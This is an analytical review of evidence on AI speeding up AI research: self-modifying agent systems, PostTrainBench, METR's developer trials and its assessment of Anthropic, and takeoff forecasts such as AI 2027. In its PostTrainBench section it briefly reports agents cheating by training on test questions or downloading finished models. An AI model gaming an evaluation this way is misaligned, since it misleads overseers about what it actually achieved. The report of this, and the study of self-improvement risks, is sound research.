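The finding shows that a benchmark score is a poor guide to which agent to modify next. The table for the Darwin Gödel Machine supports this, since the version that always modified the best agent so far ended ten points behind the full system on SWE-bench. But the finding does not show whether a much more capable designer would do better. All the agents in a run use the same language models, so their abilities differ far less than those of a designer and a successor several model generations apart.

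Wang and colleagues built the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which instead chooses parents by the pooled success rate of each agent and all its descendants. This measure predicted the best descendant much better, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, even though they left out the branch that contained it. With 800 test attempts each, the Huxley–Gödel Machine raised the score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 40% to 56.7%, and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computing time was clearer, at 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231, although some of it came from running more work in parallel.

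A longer run, from a stronger starting point, brought a smaller gain. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4% across 8,000 attempts on all 500 tasks. A good part of the improvement carried over to related tasks that the system had never used, of which the final agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its original ancestor.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates performance from design ability more cleanly. Each agent has one part that does the tasks and an editor that can rewrite both that part and itself. The researchers let agents evolve on two jobs, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training simulated robots. They then froze the editor and gave it 50 attempts to produce a good grader of solutions to math olympiad problems.

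The original editor's median gain was zero, while the evolved editor's was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving only the evolved editor to the new job brought a gain of 0.62, and moving only the part that does the tasks brought 0.10. This is good evidence that a system can become a better designer and that the skill can transfer to a new job. The evolved editors had added, for example, a memory of past attempts and a record of which changes had helped.

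The gain is less impressive than it looks. The original grader scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so fixing the format alone may have accounted for much of the 0.63. The evolved agent's advantage also shrank with time. After both agents had spent 200 iterations rewriting themselves, the original scored 0.61 and the evolved one 0.64, a difference that chance could easily explain. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

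Better evidence about failures can help as much as a better designer. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare its behaviour on two tasks, or its attempt at a task with another agent's, before it edits its code. With the language model fixed as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same harness reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These gains are far larger than the Darwin Gödel Machine's and show how much a harness can add to one model. But so few Polyglot tasks remain unsolved that the benchmark can hardly test Ord's expectation that a loop that improves only the harness will soon stop producing gains.

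All of these systems rely on an automatic score that is inexpensive to compute, and they run for few generations. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 agents on SWE-bench, two at a time, so no agent could have more than about 40 ancestors. None of the systems replaced its own language model, which is the slow and expensive part of building a successor.

### Agents that do AI research

Other experiments give agents AI research tasks and compare the results with human work. In RE-Bench (2024), METR used seven machine-learning tasks, such as making a program for a graphics chip run faster. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high.

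The agents could try out ideas more than ten times as fast, but people made better use of extra time, so a comparison at a single time budget could have favoured either side. People overtook the agents at eight hours, but that figure is now out of date, because the agents used models from 2024 and the best time horizon has since grown to about a working week. How much each side improves with extra time still matters, because developing a new model takes months.

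*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tests something closer to building a successor. An agent receives a small language model that has been through only the first, most expensive stage of training, along with one graphics processor and internet access. It has ten hours to find data, choose a training method and make the model as good as possible at one of seven tests. The experiment uses four small models, which gives 28 combinations of model and test. The table compares the average scores of models trained by the best agent in the March 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.6, with those of the starting models and the versions their developers released.

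| Test | Untrained model | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Science questions | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
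| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 tripled the models' average score by training them, but putting a few worked examples in the untrained models' prompts achieves most of that gain. The examples bring the average to 18.1 and work better than training by Opus 4.6 on four of the seven tests. Nearly all of the advantage of training over examples comes from function calling, where the model mainly has to produce a precise format.

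Agents sometimes beat the official releases on such narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's version scored 67%. The agent succeeded with far less compute, but the comparison favours it because Google had to make one model that was good at many things.

The choice of harness had a large effect here too. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7 with OpenAI's harness and 7.7 with an open-source one, barely above the untrained models' score.

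Scores rose quickly at first, from 9.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) to 17.1 for Claude Opus 4.5 (November). A full set of 28 runs with Opus 4.6 cost $600 to $750 in model fees and up to $840 for the processor, so researchers can repeat the test often. Some agents cheated, for instance by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of training one. An AI judge checked for cheating, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

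Scores have risen since then. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that improved results by adding structure to the agent's work, such as separate stages for planning, preparing data and training. One of these systems incorporates human expertise in training models, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), so a higher score can reflect better human guidance as well as a better AI designer.

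PostTrainBench also differs from recursive self-improvement in that the models the agents train are far weaker than the agents themselves, with at most about four billion parameters. Success shows that an AI system can do part of the work of building a model, but the resulting model cannot take over as the next designer. RSI-Dojo aims to get closer to recursive self-improvement. It generates many training tasks and records how agents carry them out, so that developers can train this skill into the language model itself.

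### How much AI speeds up developers

People still do part of the work in AI companies, so it also matters how much AI speeds them up. METR tested this in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do for large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Most chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

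Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. Staff at AI companies could make the same mistake when they estimate how much AI speeds them up.

Because the study chose at random which tasks allowed AI, it is good evidence that allowing AI caused the slowdown. But the developers knew their code extremely well and used tools from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about people working on unfamiliar code or about today's agents.

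METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, tested newer tools with 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, but METR thought AI probably helped developers more than it had a year earlier.

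METR also concluded that the design no longer worked well. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to accept the restriction. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 60% on five of them and makes no difference to the others. The true saving is 30%, but if the developer submits only the five tasks on which AI does not help, the measured saving is zero.

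Measuring time has also become harder, because a developer can now run several agents at once and do something else while the agents work. METR therefore decided to change the design, and the figures from the follow-up are probably too low.

Even an accurate figure would cover only part of the process by which AI improves AI. A developer who takes 18% less time per task can finish about 22% more tasks, but the next AI model will not arrive 22% sooner if experiments and training runs take as long as before.

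## What has been observed inside AI companies

Only the companies that build the leading models can see whether faster work on individual tasks also brings better models sooner. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves, as Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The main exception is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR published it in November 2026 after studying the company's internal records.

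### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not try those models itself.

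Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

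That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

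One unusually good model can also be mistaken for a faster trend. Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, scored far above its predecessors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump with that model and no lasting change of pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, and that including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

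A jump and a faster trend may both have happened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matches the data quite well. Forecasts depend on how much of the rise came from the jump. METR's line since October 2025 rises by about 29 points a year, so the old pace was about 15. If a single model accounted for 10 of the 29 points, the underlying pace would be 19 points a year, only a quarter faster than before.

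### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase in pace, a figure it described as substantially uncertain. METR had no decisive evidence on the question, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the answer, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

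If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80% share, AI's speedup would be about 1.2 times if progress were 1.3 times as fast as before, and about 2.1 times if it were three times as fast.

The forum post *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited that doubling to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to have caused it. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, so the company's doubling a year later may be the same gain from the same kind of training.

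Epoch AI's findings independently support part of this. On three of four measures, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. A new training method can therefore double the pace of improvement, and the public scores cannot show whether a doubling came from such a method or from AI assistance. METR's view that AI has since become the main cause depends on evidence it could not publish.

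Interviewees suggested several causes. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic removed from the published text.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it withheld confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check METR's reasoning.

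Anthropic's stated reason is plausible, since a description of what made its research faster could help competitors. But because of the redactions, readers must partly trust METR to accept the published conclusion. METR acknowledged this and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Researchers described early signs that this might soon change. METR therefore mainly observed people doing research with AI help, not a model designing its successor.

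### Anthropic's statements about its own progress

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI fully automated it.

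*Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic made a stronger claim about AI's effect, saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the company's report was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

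Anthropic's safety policy is the reason that a factor of two attracts so much attention. The policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which Cotra (2026) sets out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Two conditions have to hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
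2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra thought METR's assessment showed that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

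The filing is therefore weak evidence that AI has already doubled the pace. A company can meet the first condition by expecting a doubling, and the second requires only that AI is a plausible cause. The baselines also differ. METR compared recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025, when Anthropic's engineers had already been using its coding agent for months. If AI was already speeding up the work, the increase over a period without AI would be larger than METR's figure. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow during METR's baseline period, the increase over its best earlier pace would be smaller.

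### Code, speed and self-reports

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives a broader account of the company's use of AI. Its best-known figure is that a typical engineer there now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In an analysis published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps only with coding, then in the simplest model research output is proportional to the square root of code output times the square root of other work. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

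Researchers can also change how they divide their time, depending on how easily extra code can substitute for other work. The table shows three cases of the general formula, each with eight times as much code.

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up of coding | Time spent coding | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

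The overall speed-up is almost the same whether code is a poor or a good substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so coding must have become much faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good one, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up in coding is enough.

This result assumes that each line of code is as useful as before. In METR's trial with tools from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with a middle value of 1.83 gives a real increase in code of about 4.4-fold and an overall speed-up of about 2.1-fold. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value, which would make the speed-up about 1.6-fold. Kwa still thought a speed-up of more than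 2-fold was likely and considered 2.5-fold a reasonable central estimate, but others at METR disagreed.

Even if an estimate of how much faster researchers work is correct, research as a whole speeds up by less, because it also needs compute. Under one rough formula that gives labour slightly more weight than compute, research goes about 1.8 times as fast when researchers work 2.8 times as fast.

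People's own estimates are usually higher. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what it would be without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes that Anthropic define the quantity more precisely and let a third party survey its staff. By October, employees' estimates of the speed-up from the best internal model averaged about twelvefold in informal emoji polls. METR gave these polls little weight.

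A twelvefold speed-up for individuals could be consistent with a twofold speed-up in progress. If half of the time needed to produce a better model is computer time that nobody can shorten, and people finish the other half twelve times as fast, the whole process is only 1.8 times as fast. Self-reports are also unreliable, as METR's first trial with developers showed.

Reported speed-ups may also overstate how much AI increases the value of people's work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. For example, someone might use AI to make a chart in six minutes instead of an hour, a tenfold speed-up. If nobody would have made the chart without AI, then AI has saved no time and may have added little value.

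The share of code that AI writes is even harder to interpret. At Anthropic it rose from a few percent before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. If engineers write 100 lines as before and an agent adds 900 lines that nobody needs, AI has written 90% of the code and research is no faster. The share also leaves out the time people spend instructing the AI and checking its work. Anthropic found that as agents produced more code, human review became a bottleneck.

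Tests of specific research skills are more informative, though much narrower. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The task has a fixed goal and a quick test, so one would expect AI to improve at this kind of work first.

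Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged which choice was better. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement seems to be improving, but it was still well below that of researchers when they chose well.

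### Google DeepMind's different result

AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

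A month later the company's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. He said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

The two statements can both be true, because the first was about whether progress had sped up and the second was about what contributed to it. If improvements are getting harder to find, a company needs increasing research effort to keep the same pace, and AI could supply much of that effort without the index rising any faster. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer work in mind. But if he meant that AI explains why Argon did better than the trend, his remark conflicts with the October explanation. The October report is stronger evidence about the rate because, unlike the later remark, it rests on a series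 of measurements.

The contrast with Anthropic shows that the share of AI-written code is a poor measure of the pace of progress. It does not show that AI helps one company and not the other, because the two use different internal indexes and differ in staff, compute and the models they work with. Their starting points also differ, and a company that is behind can sometimes improve faster by adopting methods others have already found. FutureSearch reports that Argon entered Artificial Analysis's index in only ninth place.

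### What a company could record, and what one year can show

Companies could collect better data with fairly little effort. They could log how long each project spends on ideas, coding, waiting for compute and review, and how much human attention each stage needs. They could record when staff first get access to each new model, so that outsiders could check whether progress speeds up before or after that date. They could also give a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others and compare how many of each team's ideas improve the next model. METR has asked Anthropic for larger surveys with more detailed answer options, and for measures that would show acceleration earlier.

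These records should also include how much researchers use AI. According to dprkay's reading of a company graph, the daily cost of AI use among OpenAI's heaviest users doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 per researcher. If research speeds up because of growing spending on compute, the speedup is weaker evidence of what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, which is the case most growth models describe.

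Unlike the small experiments on self-modifying agents, Anthropic's records cover a real loop, in which AI systems help build the models that replace them. But they cover only about a year of faster progress, and nobody has observed the same company without AI. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from comparing two straight lines. It is consistent with a single rise in research speed, after which progress continues at the higher pace, or with the early part of a loop in which each model speeds up the next, because a short piece of a curve looks nearly straight.

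dprkay suspects the second pattern, with progress about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and about twice as fast more recently, but accepts that this may be noise. Several more models would help to distinguish the two. Even then, the answer could depend on the index, since a straight line in its points corresponds roughly to exponential growth in the time horizon.

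## What experts expect, and how the measurement gap affects forecasts

One company's year of faster progress is compatible with very different futures, so forecasters also have to rely on judgement. Expert surveys are of limited help, because most are about when AI will reach some level of ability, and few cover how fast AI would improve once AI systems do the research.

Suppose a survey asks when AI will be better than people at all office work. Someone who expects slow, steady progress could answer 2050, and so could someone who expects a long wait followed by an intelligence explosion.

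Answers also depend heavily on wording. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The dates also shifted considerably depending on whether respondents estimated the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability.

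*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) came closer to the question of speed. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere. The interviewers asked how AI would change the rate of progress, whether it would feed back on itself, and whether the researchers expected an intelligence explosion, but did not ask for growth rates.

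Twenty of the 25 experts named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate. Two of these 15 thought the hard part was recognising good ideas, since AI systems can easily produce many ideas.

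The main division was between companies and universities. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. Company researchers see new systems first, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. The companies also have a commercial reason to exaggerate. Academics told the interviewers that their own culture rewards scepticism, and one said that colleagues might treat anyone who raised the subject as a crackpot. The split is therefore poor evidence about which group is right.

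The sample was small and not random, and one person devised the categories for the answers. The interviews also predate most of the recent acceleration. One company researcher named a time horizon of 40 hours as an important milestone, then perhaps five doublings away. AI systems have since reached about that level. But the milestone measures how close AI is to doing the research, and progress could still speed up or slow down afterwards.

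### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra tried to work out how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. The argument has three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Training compute has not grown faster than before, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. They must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, or 2 to 3 times once one allows for doubt about the size and cause of the doubling.
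2. Better algorithms come from research labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, its speed-up must be the square of the algorithms' speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. A company that is three months ahead of its old schedule already faces the problems it would otherwise have met three months later, with more staff and chips. AI has to make up the difference, so the speed-up of labour today may need to be about 10 times.

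The first step depends on how much of past progress came from algorithms. If half did, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because the other half continues at its old pace. If two-thirds did, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

The second step is more sensitive to its assumption, which is how much weight labour has. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must have sped up 6.25 times with equal weights, about 4 times if labour has two-thirds of the weight, and almost 16 times if it has one-third. Cotra describes the final figure as very uncertain and says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

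A tenfold speed-up of researchers is close to the twelvefold speed-up in Anthropic's informal staff polls. But anyone who finds a tenfold speed-up hard to believe has a reason to doubt that AI caused the doubling.

Before METR's assessment, most forecasters thought the effects were much smaller. Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and calculates that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

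Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds. Better AI systems would speed up researchers further, which would bring still better systems sooner. If this happens, an extrapolation that Cotra calls "naive" leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Compounding makes little difference at first. If progress stays at twice its old pace, the next year brings two years' worth of progress and the next two years bring four. If the pace instead doubles again every six months, the next year brings three years' worth and the next two years bring 15. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, says a one-time doubling could lead to superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029, and compounding makes 2027 plausible.

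Linch sees no strong reason to expect the acceleration to stop. Davidson is less sure, concluding that the evidence favours acceleration but that "it could still go either way". AI labour seems to have grown surprisingly fast given how much benchmark scores rose, which strengthens one part of the feedback loop. The doubling is also evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but it does not test the more moderate view that limited compute will cap progress at several times today's pace.

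### How two forecasts represent difficulty

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. The forecast behind it, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), assumes that a superhuman coder will exist by March 2027 and estimates how long people would need to reach each further milestone without AI help and with a fixed stock of chips. It uses this human-only time to measure how hard it is to design a successor. A simulation then divides that time by the speed-up from AI, which grows on the way to each milestone.

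| Next milestone | Human-only time (80% interval) | Speed-up at the start | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI equal to the best researcher, but faster and cheaper | 4 years (1.5–10), with a 15% chance of zero | 5× | July 2027 |
| AI vastly better than the best researcher | 19 years (2.3–380) | 25× | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | 250× | April 2028 |

The human-only times are mostly judgements. For the first, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a probability and a rough duration to each of three cases: the coder already has the missing skills, it needs new training, or researchers must first solve a scientific problem. They later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

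Years of human work are a sensible unit, but nobody can observe people spending 95 years on the last step. The milestones also need a cardinal scale of skill, because they define a "vastly better" researcher as one whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median researcher, both measured in doublings of skill.

The forecast varies greatly depending on which values within its own intervals are used. At a speed-up of 250 times, 95 years of human work would take less than five months, but a million years of work would take 500 years even at the final speed-up of 2,000 times. The 80% interval for superintelligence therefore runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

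The AI Futures Project, to which both forecasters belong, replaced this method in December 2025. In its newer model, difficulty depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Improvements in AI systems' research taste, meaning their skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, counteract this difficulty. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more compute. Otherwise, the intelligence explosion can stall until more compute becomes available.

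Data support only some of the values in the model, and the rest are intuitive guesses. With Lifland's values, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% to allow for things outside the model, such as AI systems that also improve chips. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on how fast takeoff would be than on when it would begin.

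Changing the structure of such models can affect their forecasts as much as new facts can. The new model's median date for fully automated coding is three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model's, mostly because it better models how AI speeds up research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a smaller model with similar weaknesses. More steeply diminishing returns and slower automation delayed its result most, while the other inputs had modest effects. The model implies that software will become between a thousand and a hundred million times as efficient by 2035.

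The forecast dates moved again after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the assessment that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. They now all expect AI to match the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

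Lifland and colleagues reached this date in several ways. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. Extending recent trends in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. Most of these methods use the same evidence from Anthropic, so their rough agreement adds less support than it would if they were independent. The matching simulations also came from a model under which a 1.7-fold speed-up was very unlikely, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish what was wrong with the model.

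### One forecast under different assumptions

A small example shows which unknowns matter most. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the first doubling of their efficiency takes three months, and superintelligence is ten doublings away. Suppose also that labour and experiment compute have equal weight, as in Cotra's argument, and that the returns ratio r is 3, so doubling all research inputs makes AI systems eight times as efficient. The table shows what happens when one or two of these assumptions change.

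| Change | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 months | 25 months |
| First doubling takes six months | 38 months | 50 months |
| Compute has three-quarters of the weight | 39 months | 9 years |
| r is 1 | 19 years | 617 years |
| Compute has three-quarters of the weight and r is 1 | 66 years | 12,000 years |

The capability scale affects how fast progress seems to be now, which sets the length of the first doubling in the example. Todd notes that Claude Mythos Preview was on trend on Epoch AI's index, by outside estimates, but represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version. A commenter replied that both results came from the same Anthropic data, converted to a different scale. If the first doubling in the example takes twice as long, so does every later one, but progress still accelerates.

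The scale also determines how many doublings of efficiency away superintelligence is. If each doubling adds only half as much capability as expected, superintelligence is 20 doublings away instead of 10. Under the original assumptions, the extra doublings add only six months to the forecast, because later doublings are so quick.

The other two changes make successive doublings slower instead of faster. When compute has three-quarters of the weight, extra AI labour no longer keeps up with the growing difficulty, and each doubling takes about 6% longer than the last. The tenth doubling comes at nearly the same time as in the slow-start case, but the twentieth takes more than twice as long to arrive. When r is 1, each doubling takes 41% longer, and a forecast of 19 months becomes 19 years. Both values of r lie close to the ends of Ho and Whitfill's range for language models, so existing data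 provide little basis for choosing between these forecasts.

METR's assessment provides a rough check on the weight of compute. With three-quarters of the weight on compute, AI would have had to speed up research labour about 39-fold to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. Even Anthropic's staff do not report a speedup close to that. But the weights may change, and compute could become a tighter limit as AI labour becomes more plentiful.

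A benchmark scale can also leave out a skill that research needs. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model to include the ability to tell whether a better test score represents a real improvement. If this skill improves as quickly as the rest of research taste, AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. The delay is only 20 months because other gains still compound.

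In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects a larger gap between skills. AI systems may surpass people at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, which would make experiments much easier, but Lambert does not expect dramatically different models as a result. This would look like an intelligence explosion on a scale dominated by coding.

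### What to do with the uncertainty

With ranges this wide, there is good reason not to treat 2027 as a settled date. In the example, progress accelerates only if returns are high and compute is not too important, and changing either value is enough to make it slow down. Forecasters also have a poor record with their own models, whose dates moved by years in 2025 and moved back in 2026. Neither point justifies ignoring the fast scenarios, since the forecasters' latest error was to expect too little acceleration.

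The opposite response is to prepare, because nobody can rule out a fast scenario. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people cannot always leave the resulting problems, such as new weapons or AI-enabled autocracy, to future AI systems. Some preparations would have to begin before anyone knows how fast progress will be.

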